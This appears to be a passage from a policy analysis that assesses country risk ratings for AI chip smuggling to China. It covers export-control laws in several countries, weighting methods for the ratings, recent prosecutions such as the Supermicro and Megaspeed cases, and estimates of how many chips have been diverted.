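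According to the ministry's announcement, anyone sending abroad an item that is not on Malaysia's strategic items list must also give 30 days' notice if they know or suspect it will be misused. TrendForce's description leaves out this condition, so read literally it would cover even ordinary goods such as rubber gloves. The ministry said the measures were meant to close gaps while it considered adding AI chips to the list.

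The phrase "of American origin" could cause trouble because customs officers normally assign origin by where a product was made, which for Nvidia's H200 is Taiwan. The ministry presumably means chips under American export controls, since the rule would otherwise miss most of the chips it is meant to cover. The permit requirement also applies only to goods crossing the border, so it doesn't affect a company that hands its servers to a Chinese-owned neighbour in Johor or rents them out.

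The other governments have mostly relied on general laws for strategic goods. Singapore has its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, India its SCOMET list of controlled dual-use items, and Taiwan its permit system for strategic high-tech commodities. The UAE's 2021 law and Thailand's 2019 law both focus on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade only in October 2025.

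Whether these laws cover a particular AI server depends largely on its specifications. Many national lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on arms and dual-use goods. The agreement has long covered very powerful computers, so a large AI server may need a local permit. But the United States sets its own thresholds for AI chips, and a chip can exceed them without appearing on another country's list. A yes-or-no entry for "has an export control law" would be "yes" for all seven countries and would not show this difference.

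In June 2025, Taiwan went beyond its general list by adding the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to a list of buyers for whom exporters need government approval. It had earlier matched its list of goods banned for Russia and Belarus to Washington's, after BIS named Taiwan as a transshipment point. Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States promises "alignment" on export controls, and Yee (2026) asks in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* how much more this requires Taiwan to do.

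The best-known local prosecution is in Singapore, where in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men arrested over diverted servers with fraud, for allegedly deceiving the suppliers about who would use the machines. Prosecutors didn't need to prove that the reexport was illegal, because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods. An analyst who counts only export control convictions would miss this case. Fulcrum suggests that the alleged diversion through a Bangkok firm may illustrate inadequacies in Thailand's domestic controls, which it contrasts with Singapore's robust ones.

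Governments can cooperate in some ways without passing new laws. Germany will not ship licensed goods to the UAE until the Emirati government has stamped the buyer's end-user statement, according to Albright and colleagues. The stamp doesn't prove that the goods will stay in the country, but it makes a particular ministry answerable for the buyer. Whether a country has a similar arrangement for AI chips would be a useful and easily checked indicator.

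### The governments' own case

No state has to enforce another state's export law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every country to control goods for weapons of mass destruction, but nothing comparable exists for AI chips, and other governments had no part in making the American restrictions. Singapore's government has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but that it expects companies to take them into account and does not condone using Singapore to evade them. A rating that marks a country down for lacking an AI chip rule therefore measures the country's agreement with American policy as well as the quality of its institutions.

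American policy has also been hard to follow. The United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. US rules on H200s for China depend on where the chips are shipped from, so a Malaysian court could punish someone for sending China a chip that American companies may sell there. *US Export Controls Are Testing the Limits of US-India Cooperation* (Cromer, 2026) reports that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from a rules-based export regime.

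Fulcrum describes Southeast Asian governments that want data-centre investment from both American and Chinese companies, and that risk US sanctions if they are lax and a loss of Chinese capital if they are strict. It argues that for many of them the main constraint is capacity. A regulator in Bangkok or Hanoi may sincerely want to know who owns a data-centre tenant but have nobody on staff who can find out.

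The 2007 notice combined these two situations in the phrase "unwilling or unable". A rating should record them separately, because training and staff help only a government that is willing to use them. The 2010 law came closer to separating them. It lets the president hold off on requiring licences when a government is taking steps to fix its controls, and provides for American officials to help.

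## Combining the indicators into a country rating

Information about a country's distributors, ports and export control law still has to be combined into an overall rating. Grunewald and Aird did this for 16 countries in October 2023. It was a first attempt, made when there were hardly any smuggling cases to learn from, and they said the list should change as more information came out. They printed their main indicators next to their judgements, so readers can see what the ratings depend on.

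### The 2023 table

Grunewald and Aird set aside Western countries and used data to narrow down the rest, but they kept a few countries for other reasons, such as Laos's border with China. They based each country's rating on two rough guesses, one about buying chips there covertly and one about shipping them to China. The first combines how easily someone could import a moderate number of chips with how suspicious a large number would look.

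"Major" again means the top 20 for cargo airports and the top 50 for container ports.

| Country | Distributors | Chinese widely spoken | Major airport | Major port | Buy | Ship | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singapore | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vietnam | 2 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
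| India | 5 | no | no | yes | yes | maybe | yes |
| Indonesia | 2 | no | no | yes | yes | maybe | yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | no | no | yes | yes | maybe | yes |
| Taiwan | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | maybe | yes |
| Thailand | 3 | no | no | yes | yes | maybe | yes |
| Philippines | 1 | no | no | yes | maybe | yes | yes |
| Brazil | 2 | no | no | yes | maybe | maybe | no |
| Mexico | 1 | no | no | no | maybe | maybe | no |
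| Sri Lanka | 0 | no | no | yes | maybe | maybe | no |
| Kazakhstan | 1 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Pakistan | 0 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Laos | 0 | no | no | no | no | maybe | no |

A country counts as a potential reexport country if one of the two judgements is yes and the other is at least maybe. Ten countries meet this rule, and they are listed in the upper part of the table. Brazil, Mexico and Sri Lanka don't qualify because they have two maybes. Kazakhstan and Pakistan have a yes for shipping but don't qualify because they have a no for buying.

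No country got a "no" for shipping, so every country with a "yes" for buying made the list. The shipping judgement mattered only for the four countries with a "maybe" for buying, and of those only the Philippines made the list. Grunewald and Aird considered buying the more important step, but their rule treats the two steps alike. Requiring a "yes" for buying would have removed the Philippines and left nine countries.

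Later that month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Grunewald co-wrote, named nine "key third countries", the same ten without Saudi Arabia. It gave no reason for the change. Grunewald and Aird had said their list would shrink if the US required licences for AI chips going to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The US was reportedly about to do so, but the new list still included the UAE. They had also guessed that licence requirements for both countries would cut smuggling by about 10 per cent in a scenario in which shell companies place many small orders. The two countries made up a fifth of the original list, so Grunewald and Aird evidently did not consider all ten equally important.

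### How much depends on judgement

Taiwan and Singapore do well on every indicator in the table, but Taiwan got only a maybe for shipping. Grunewald and Aird don't say why. Political tension with the mainland or the strength of Taiwan's export controls could explain it, though they also mention close business ties with the mainland, which would support a higher rating. They rated Saudi Arabia higher than the data suggest, giving it a yes for buying despite a count of zero distributors.

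The Philippines' place on the list depends on its "yes" for shipping, where Thailand got a "maybe". That difference is hard to explain from Grunewald and Aird's own ordering of the factors. Thailand had the busier port and its public viewed China more favourably, and the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. Both countries export a lot of electronics to Hong Kong, which Grunewald and Aird used as a stand-in for China. The Philippines ranked slightly worse for corruption, but they gave corruption little weight for shipping.

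To test how well the printed data work without judgement, one can replace the two guesses, about buying and shipping, with a crude formula. For buying, two or more distributors count as a yes, one as a maybe and none as a no. For shipping, having both a major airport and a major port counts as a yes, having only one of them as a maybe and having neither as a no. With these ratings, the original rule selects nine countries: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the UAE and Vietnam. The formula adds Brazil to the published list and drops the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, so it gives a different result for three of the 16 countries.

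Readers can also use the formula to try different cut-offs. The port test's cut-off is the obvious one to tighten, because 12 of the 16 countries pass that test.

| Change | Which countries now fail the test | Who leaves the formula's list |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 ports instead of top 50 | Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Brazil | Brazil |
| Top 20 ports | Also Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Indonesia, India | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Vietnam |
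| Top 15 airports instead of top 20 | Singapore and the UAE, leaving only Taiwan | Nobody |

Vietnam would miss a top-20 port test by one place and drop off the list. A top-15 airport test would have less effect, because Singapore and the UAE would still have a major port and so would still get a "maybe" for shipping. The year of the data also matters, since Singapore, Taiwan and the UAE would all pass the top-15 test with the 2025 airport ranks.

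None of these cut-offs would have directly changed the published list, since Grunewald and Aird did not use a formula to reach their judgements. A better test of their list is to change one judgement at a time by one step, from yes to maybe or from maybe to no, or the reverse, and see which countries join or leave. Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Vietnam would stay on the list after any single downgrade, but the other six would drop out. Among the countries off the list, Brazil, Mexico and Sri Lanka would join if either of their maybes became a yes, and Kazakhstan and Pakistan would join if their no for buying became a maybe. Only Laos would need more than one upgrade.

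Eleven of the 16 results would change if a rough guess were one step different. Readers would do better to treat the 2023 list as three groups: four countries that are clearly in, one that is clearly out, and 11 on which reasonable people could disagree.

### A weighted score

Many raters prefer a numerical score, which can rank countries as well as sort them into groups. The example below uses five of the 16 countries and three indicators from the 2023 study. It converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean more risk. A country gets 20 points for each distributor and two points for every place its busiest port ranks above 51st in the world. Its score for weak rule of law is its corruption rank as a percentage of the 180 countries ranked. The example leaves out airports because 13 of the 16 countries would score zero on them.

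| Country | Distributors | Port | Weak rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 100 | 50 | 47 |
| Taiwan | 100 | 68 | 14 |
| Malaysia | 60 | 76 | 34 |
| Singapore | 60 | 98 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 78 |

The rater then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The weights sum to one. If ports get half the weight and the other two indicators a quarter each, Singapore scores 0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 98 + 0.25 × 3, or about 64.8. The next table shows the scores when each indicator in turn gets half the weight, with ranks in brackets.

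| Country | Half on distributors | Half on ports | Half on rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 74.3 (1) | 61.8 (3) | 61.0 (1) |
| Taiwan | 70.5 (2) | 62.5 (2) | 49.0 (3) |
| Malaysia | 57.5 (3) | 61.5 (4) | 51.0 (2) |
| Singapore | 55.3 (4) | 64.8 (1) | 41.0 (4) |
| Pakistan | 19.5 (5) | 19.5 (5) | 39.0 (5) |

Singapore ranks first or fourth depending only on the weights. With half the weight on ports, only about three points separate the top four countries, so their order means very little. Pakistan has no distributors or major ports and ranks last in every column. But if rule of law got 60 per cent of the weight and the other two indicators 20 per cent each, Pakistan would rise to third, ahead of Taiwan and Singapore.

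Seemingly minor scoring choices can affect the ranking as much as the weights do. If the rater keeps half the weight on ports but replaces the port scale with the study's yes-or-no test, scored as 100 or 0, Singapore falls from first to fourth because its port now counts for no more than India's. If the rater keeps half the weight on distributors but leaves out the doubtful AMD entries and gives 25 points for each Nvidia distributor, Singapore rises from fourth to second.

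Distributors, port ranks and corruption ranks have no common unit, so a rater cannot derive the right weights from them directly. A rater could choose the weights that best fit known smuggling cases, but there are few cases per country. Grunewald and Aird instead rank the factors by importance, with local demand first among the four factors for buying. A common way to turn such a ranking into numbers is to average all the sets of weights consistent with it, which for four factors gives about 52, 27, 15 and 6 per cent. But nearly equal weights, or almost all the weight on demand, would also fit the ranking, so the percentages are less well founded than their precision suggests.

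A rating based on a weighted score should give each country's range of ranks under several plausible sets of weights. In this example, India would be listed as "first to third" and Singapore as "first to fourth", so readers could see how uncertain the ranking is.

### Adding or multiplying

When a rater adds scores, a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. This describes smuggling poorly, because someone has to get hold of the chips and also get them out of the country. If these steps are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of managing both is 25 per cent. If the chances are 90 and 10 per cent, it is 9 per cent. The average is the same in both cases, so adding the scores would miss this difference, which multiplying them captures.

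The 2023 rule is consistent with either adding or multiplying the two judgements. If a yes scores two points, a maybe one and a no zero, the ten listed countries are exactly those with a sum of at least three, and also exactly those with a product of at least two. The two methods can rank the other countries differently. Brazil and Kazakhstan both have a sum of two, but Brazil's product is one and Kazakhstan's is zero.

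Multiplying the scores has a different problem, because a single zero makes the total zero. Saudi Arabia's distributor count is zero, so its total would be zero despite its large chip orders. Very low scores are almost as bad. If the rater multiplies the three scores in the example and takes the cube root to return to the original scale, Singapore gets 26, compared with a plain average of 54, because it scores 3 for weak rule of law. Multiplying by that score amounts to assuming that clean government almost rules out diversion, and the arrests in Singapore are evidence against that.

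A reasonable compromise is to add together indicators that are alternative signs of the same thing, such as distributors and AI investment, and multiply only the totals for steps that a smuggler cannot skip. This still assumes that both steps happen in one country. Grunewald and Aird acknowledge that smugglers often send goods through several countries, and describe a route in which someone buys chips in Europe, legally reexports them to Southeast Asia and ships them to China from there. They say they did not think deeply about such routes.

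The rule leaves out many possible routes. The paper's table has nine countries with a yes for buying and seven with a yes for shipping, which makes 63 combinations, and only four of those stay within one country. Kazakhstan and Pakistan, which the rule excludes, are the last stop in 18 of the 63. A list of 63 routes would be too long to use, but a rating could publish the buying and shipping scores separately. A distributor in Dubai could then check the buying score, and a customs officer on the Kazakh border could check the shipping score.

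### Counting the same thing twice

Three of the four factors that Grunewald and Aird considered for buying (rule of law, alignment with China and language) are also among their five for shipping. If a rater adds a buying score to a shipping score, all three count twice. There is some reason to do this, since the same government polices both steps. But any error in the data also counts twice, and a corruption rank is only a rough measure of export enforcement.

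Indicators can also overlap within a single step. The study's four stand-ins for local demand all tend to be high in countries with a large technology industry. If a rater gives equal weight to each of them and to port traffic, local demand makes up 80 per cent of the score, even if the rater didn't intend that. Airports and ports overlap too, so giving a point for each counts much the same fact twice for big logistics hubs.

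Raters usually average related indicators into one group score before applying any weights, to avoid counting the same thing twice. They can also test each indicator by removing it and recalculating the ratings. If the ranks hardly change, the indicator either overlapped with others or had too little weight to matter, and the rater can leave it out and have one less figure to keep up to date.

### Large and small countries

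Most of these indicators grow with the size of the country or its trade. If a rater wants to adjust for size, the country's legitimate chip imports or data-centre capacity would be a better divisor than population, which has little to do with how many AI chips a country buys. India has five distributors for about 1.4 billion people and Singapore has three for six million, so Singapore has roughly 140 times as many per head. Dividing by population would move India from the top of the distributor column to near the bottom.

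Whether to adjust for the size of a country's chip imports depends on who will use the rating. If one country imports 100,000 AI chips and smugglers divert 1 per cent of them, while another imports 5,000 and smugglers divert 10 per cent, the first loses 1,000 chips and the second 500. An agency posting inspectors should rank the first country higher, but a seller checking an order should rank the second higher. Neither can get a clear answer from a rating that mixes totals, such as port traffic, with rates, such as corruption.

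### The White House's three tiers

The White House's August 2026 report on tariff evasion sorts far more countries than the 2023 study. A reader looking for an official list of "transshipment" countries could easily mistake the report for a rating for AI chips.

| Tier | Label | Members | Members also on the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diversified Scale Leaders | Canada, European Union, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Taiwan | India, Taiwan |
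| 2 | Scale Leaders, Significant Economic Integration with China | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Turkey, Vietnam | Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |
| 3 | Small, Opportunistic Chinese Targets | 24 smaller economies, including Cambodia, Panama, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | Philippines, Singapore, UAE |

The White House refers to more than 40 countries. The table has 38 entries, one of which is the European Union, and counting the EU's 27 members separately brings the total to 64. The table includes 14 of Grunewald and Aird's original 16 countries, with nine of the ten on the 2023 list and five of the six they left off. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan are missing.

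The tiers mostly reflect size rather than risk. Tier 1 countries have big, varied economies and handle large volumes of goods linked to China. Tier 2 adds close ties to Chinese supply chains. Tier 3 is for smaller economies with some particular attraction, such as a free-trade zone, cheap labour, good port access or weak customs enforcement. The White House gives no numerical cutoffs between tiers. Since any one attraction is enough, Tier 3 includes Laos and Myanmar as well as Singapore and Switzerland, which a separate table in the same report describes as logistics platforms with advanced customs. Reading Tier 3 as "lowest risk" would mean rating Singapore and the UAE, two of the four firmest entries on the 2023 list, as less risky than Canada.

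A long list can still be useful if it covers only a small part of trade. Suppose listed countries send 20 per cent of all shipments and all of the illegal ones. A shipment from a listed country is then five times as likely to be illegal as the average shipment. If listed countries instead send 80 per cent of all shipments, and still all of the illegal ones, it is only 1.25 times as likely. The White House list leaves out few of America's large suppliers apart from China, so knowing that a country is listed can help only a little in judging whether a particular shipment is illegal.

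The separate table is more useful, because it groups countries by what happens to the goods there, which helps inspectors decide what to check. In some countries, companies do light assembly or packaging and claim that the product is now local. For these, the White House recommends checking factory capacity, equipment and the source of components. In others, companies mainly store goods, change the invoices and send them on. For these, it recommends checking bonded warehouses, shipping documents and how long goods stayed in the country. Yet the table, which the White House presents as illustrative, leaves out Mexico, India and Vietnam, the three hubs in the Commerce Department's shipment-matching estimate.

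American customs officers can screen arriving cargo by computer, so a long list of countries adds little work for them, but end-use checks on AI chips require someone to travel. In 2021 BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks, on goods of all kinds, in 49 countries, according to Grunewald and Aird. Spread evenly, the same number would allow 100 checks per country on a list of ten but only about 16 on a list of 64.

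The problem is clearest in Southeast Asia, where BIS's one export control officer also has to cover Australasia, according to CNAS. Six of the ten countries on the 2023 list are in that officer's territory, already a lot for one person. The White House table includes nine of Southeast Asia's 11 countries, so using it to set priorities would rule out only Brunei and Timor-Leste.

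## Testing the ratings against known smuggling cases

Grunewald and Aird had hardly any smuggling cases to check their 2023 list against. There are now enough for a first attempt, though most are still unproven. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

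### The main cases since 2023

The $390 million of servers in the Singapore fraud case of February 2025 went from Singapore to Malaysia. Epoch AI lists what appear to be the same servers in two entries totaling about 15,600 H100s. A conviction would prove that the three accused men lied to suppliers, but not necessarily that the servers went on to China.

In the largest case, which began in March 2026, US prosecutors accused a co-founder of Supermicro of arranging to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifies an amount only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth reached China, but it also says that most of the servers the sham company ordered for the defendants were diverted there. The co-founder has pleaded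 not guilty. A former contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, and a former sales manager is a fugitive.

The sham company may be Thai. According to Fulcrum, US authorities in May 2026 named a Bangkok firm that allegedly helped divert servers also worth billions of dollars. The two accounts probably describe the same scheme, but that is inferred from the amounts and the region.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the Supermicro case. They allege that he financed servers for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Supermicro. Supermicro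 blames "three rogue individuals" and says it has blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, according to *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports date from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS, although other accounts say the company was only founded in 2023. The main reason for suspicion is that roughly 50,000 GPUs are unaccounted for.

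The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check there. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It doesn't say that any diversion took place.

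Other governments have reached no firm conclusion either. Singapore's police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Malaysian officials are checking whether Megaspeed and its local affiliate reexported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

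Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says it has systems for complying with US export controls. Its contracts partly support a legal explanation, because a company that rents out computing capacity needs its servers to stay where they are. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025, including agreements with a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba for capacity through 2028. But Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. That shows restricted chips reached the site, but not that they were the ones missing from Megaspeed.

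### Smaller cases

Some cases begin with a buyer in the United States. The owner of EarthMade Computer, a California reseller, allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade over $176 million in ten months. In Florida, prosecutors say a sham property company sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025.

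In another case, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and later 500 more, on behalf of supposed buyers in Thailand. Both orders failed, the first because of a company's compliance checks. No servers went to Thailand, so the case shows only that the accused thought a Thai buyer would look plausible.

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over the illegal sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the central figure.

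Nvidia says that its checks have led to prosecutions and that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company doesn't service diverted systems. In December 2026 it said it was cooperating with the US government and examining possible export control violations. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened several customers down the supply chain.

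| Case | Countries on the route | Size | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Singapore, Malaysia | $390 million | Charged | CNAS |
| Supermicro | Southeast Asia, reportedly Thailand | $2.5 billion | Charged; one guilty plea | The Straits Times |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Alleged; company not charged | Epoch AI |
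| EarthMade | Malaysia, Singapore | Over $300 million | Charged | Kovar |
| Florida property company | Thailand, Malaysia | 400 A100s | Charged | Gerut |
| Orders for supposed Thai buyers | None; orders failed | 1,250 servers | Charged | Gerut |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Charged | China Economic Review |
| Shipments in trade records | Vietnam, India, Malaysia | $13.4 million | Alleged by researchers | C4ADS |
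| Hao Global | Not given | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI also lists about 1,600 H100s in a case against the company ALX Solutions, and several sellers whom journalists found in China. The sellers range from a college student with six A100s to a broker with 4,800 chips. Epoch AI's table doesn't list the countries that any of these chips passed through.

### Fifty shipments in trade records

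C4ADS used trade data rather than prosecutions to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs from 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to mainland China and Hong Kong. They averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. They are the only evidence in the table against Vietnam and India.

C4ADS also found in Chinese government records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The purchases confirm that restricted chips reach such buyers, but they don't help to rate third countries.

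C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. A server declared only as a computer would not appear in the total. The total may also include a few chips that were going back to a supplier for repair, since a trade record might not show this. The study is good evidence that these three routes exist, but it can't show how much they carry compared with routes through other countries.

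### How many chips have reached China?

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed attempt to measure the whole trade. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, repeatedly drawing random values for each uncertain number. The first method starts from known cases of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming, for example, that smugglers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been uncovered, using a middle value of 25 per cent. This method gives a median of 530,000.

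The second method starts from the market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips. Epoch AI gives more weight to the first method when it combines the two, but the combined estimate is still closer to the second. Both sets of results have a long upper tail, and averaging them raises the median.

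The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators find roughly a quarter to a third of cases, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is similar. Two other estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are within Epoch AI's range, but they add limited support because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its second method on CNAS's.

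Epoch AI doesn't divide its total by transit country, but its list of cases allows a rough estimate. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 90 per cent, so nearly all the diversion alleged so far, by volume, involves a few companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since connected them, so it may have counted some chips twice. The overlap could be small if Supermicro did block Megaspeed in February 2025, before the $510 million of servers reached China.

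These figures are far above Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast that smugglers could bring 5,500 cutting-edge chips into China in 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times as many. The error is even larger than it looks, because the forecast assumed no new measures against smuggling, and governments and sellers took some. A small part of the gap arose because the controls later covered more types of chip.

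Grunewald and Aird foresaw the kind of buyer that might be involved. In one of their two scenarios, which they expected to yield more chips than small orders from distributors, real cloud companies ordered in bulk as fronts for smugglers. But their central estimate for that scenario was 14,000 chips in 2025, and the Supermicro case alone involves about 80,000.

### Scoring the 2023 list

Six of the ten countries that Grunewald and Aird named in 2023 have since appeared on the route in at least one case.

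| Country | Cases | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 5 | Criminal charges |
| Singapore | 3 | Criminal charges |
| Thailand | 2 | Criminal charges |
| Taiwan | 1 | Criminal charges |
| India | 1 | Trade records |
| Vietnam | 1 | Trade records |
| Indonesia, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 0 | – |

This count includes the reported Thai link in the Supermicro case but not the failed orders.

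None of the six rated countries left off the list (Brazil, Kazakhstan, Laos, Mexico, Pakistan and Sri Lanka) has appeared in a known smuggling case. Six countries picked at random from the 16 would all be on the list only about 2.6 per cent of the time. The list therefore did better than chance, but that is a low standard for raters who already knew that Singapore is a trading hub and Pakistan has few AI chips.

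The list was less successful at showing which of its countries mattered most. Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and the UAE had the most secure places on it, and all but the UAE have appeared in known smuggling cases. Thailand would have dropped off the list if either judgement had been one step lower, yet it may have been the route for the largest case.

The four countries without a case may still have been rated correctly. BIS began to require licences for AI chips going to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in late 2023, which may have discouraged smugglers from using those countries. A rating that leads to effective action can look wrong afterwards because the smuggling it predicted never happens. Gerut quotes a lawyer who expects BIS to post agents in the UAE and Turkey because controlled goods have passed through them, but the lawyer was also talking about goods bound for Russia. One of the Megaspeed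 companies on the Entity List has "PT" in its name, the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. This is weak evidence of an Indonesian connection, and BIS lists the company under Malaysia.

### Routes that the list could not include

Several of these cases began in the United States, which a list of third countries does not cover. EarthMade bought its servers in California, and the Florida case involved a company in Tampa. A Malaysian customs officer might have stopped those goods later, but a check on the American buyer could have stopped them before they left. Even an accurate rating of Malaysia would not have given the American seller a reason to look more closely at a customer in California.

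Hong Kong is missing from the ratings because it counts as part of China, but some of the shipments C4ADS found went there first, so investigators still need to know about it.

They also excluded Western countries before rating the rest. The routes in the table give this decision some support, since they include no Western country other than the United States. But investigators may also have assumed that Western countries were unlikely hubs and looked elsewhere. Other kinds of export violation do occur through allied countries. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the American company Applied Materials for illegally sending chipmaking equipment to China through its subsidiary in South Korea, which was also not among the 16 countries.

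A more serious gap is that the 2023 list rates each country separately and doesn't identify links between them. The EarthMade servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore, the Florida chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and the servers in the Singapore fraud case went to Malaysia. The list contains all three countries, but Malaysia is in every case, so ratings for pairs of countries would have been more useful to an inspector there.

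### Would a simpler list have done as well?

A simpler method, which ignores distributors and corruption, is to list the Asian economies that export the most electronics to China. The order depends on the year and the product codes, but a reasonable list would be Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. The table compares this list and several official or shorter ones with the six countries that have appeared in smuggling cases.

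| List | Countries | Of these, in cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, 2023 | 10 | 6 | None |
| Its four most secure members | 4 | 3 | India, Taiwan, Thailand |
| Large Asian electronics exporters to China | 8 | 5 | India |
| The same, without Japan and South Korea | 6 | 5 | India |
| BIS, November 2026 | 5 | 3 | India, Taiwan, Vietnam |
| White House, August 2026 | 64 | 6 | None |

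The simple list does nearly as well as the 2023 study with fewer countries, and a larger share of its countries match known cases if Japan and South Korea are left out. The similar results are expected, because Grunewald and Aird ranked electronics exports to China second among their factors for shipping. Compared with the six-country version, their extra analysis added India, which has appeared in trade records, and Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have not appeared at all.

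Neither government list is a fair comparison for the ratings. The White House list, which was made to address tariff evasion, includes every country in the known smuggling cases because it covers so much of the world. BIS wrote its list after most of these cases had become public, and included Brazil, which has no known case. The BIS list also had a different purpose, since the November rule covers remote use of chips as well as reexports.

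There are only six countries to find, so one new case could change the comparison. A single Indonesian indictment would raise the 2023 list to seven out of ten and give the simple list a second miss.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

Investigators find more cases where they look more often. Suppose smugglers divert one in ten shipments sent to each of two countries, and officials inspect 90 shipments in the first country and ten in the second. Officials would expect to find nine cases in the first and one in the second, although the two countries are equally risky. If they inspected more shipments in the first country because it was on a list of likely hubs, the nine cases would seem to prove the list right.

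This circularity could easily affect Southeast Asia. BIS has an officer in Singapore, and Singapore's police helped with the Megaspeed check. Cases are easier to find in countries that cooperate with Washington, so a country that refuses inspections may keep a clean record. American prosecutors also have better access to witnesses and documents when the seller is American, so they are less likely to discover a sale between a Taiwanese server maker and an Indonesian buyer.

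Uneven access to shipment records creates a similar bias. Data companies sell records of individual shipments for some countries, including India and Vietnam, but records for others are much harder to get. C4ADS could find small shipments through India and Vietnam because it could search these records. Similar findings may be missing for the UAE only because nobody outside its customs service can search its records.

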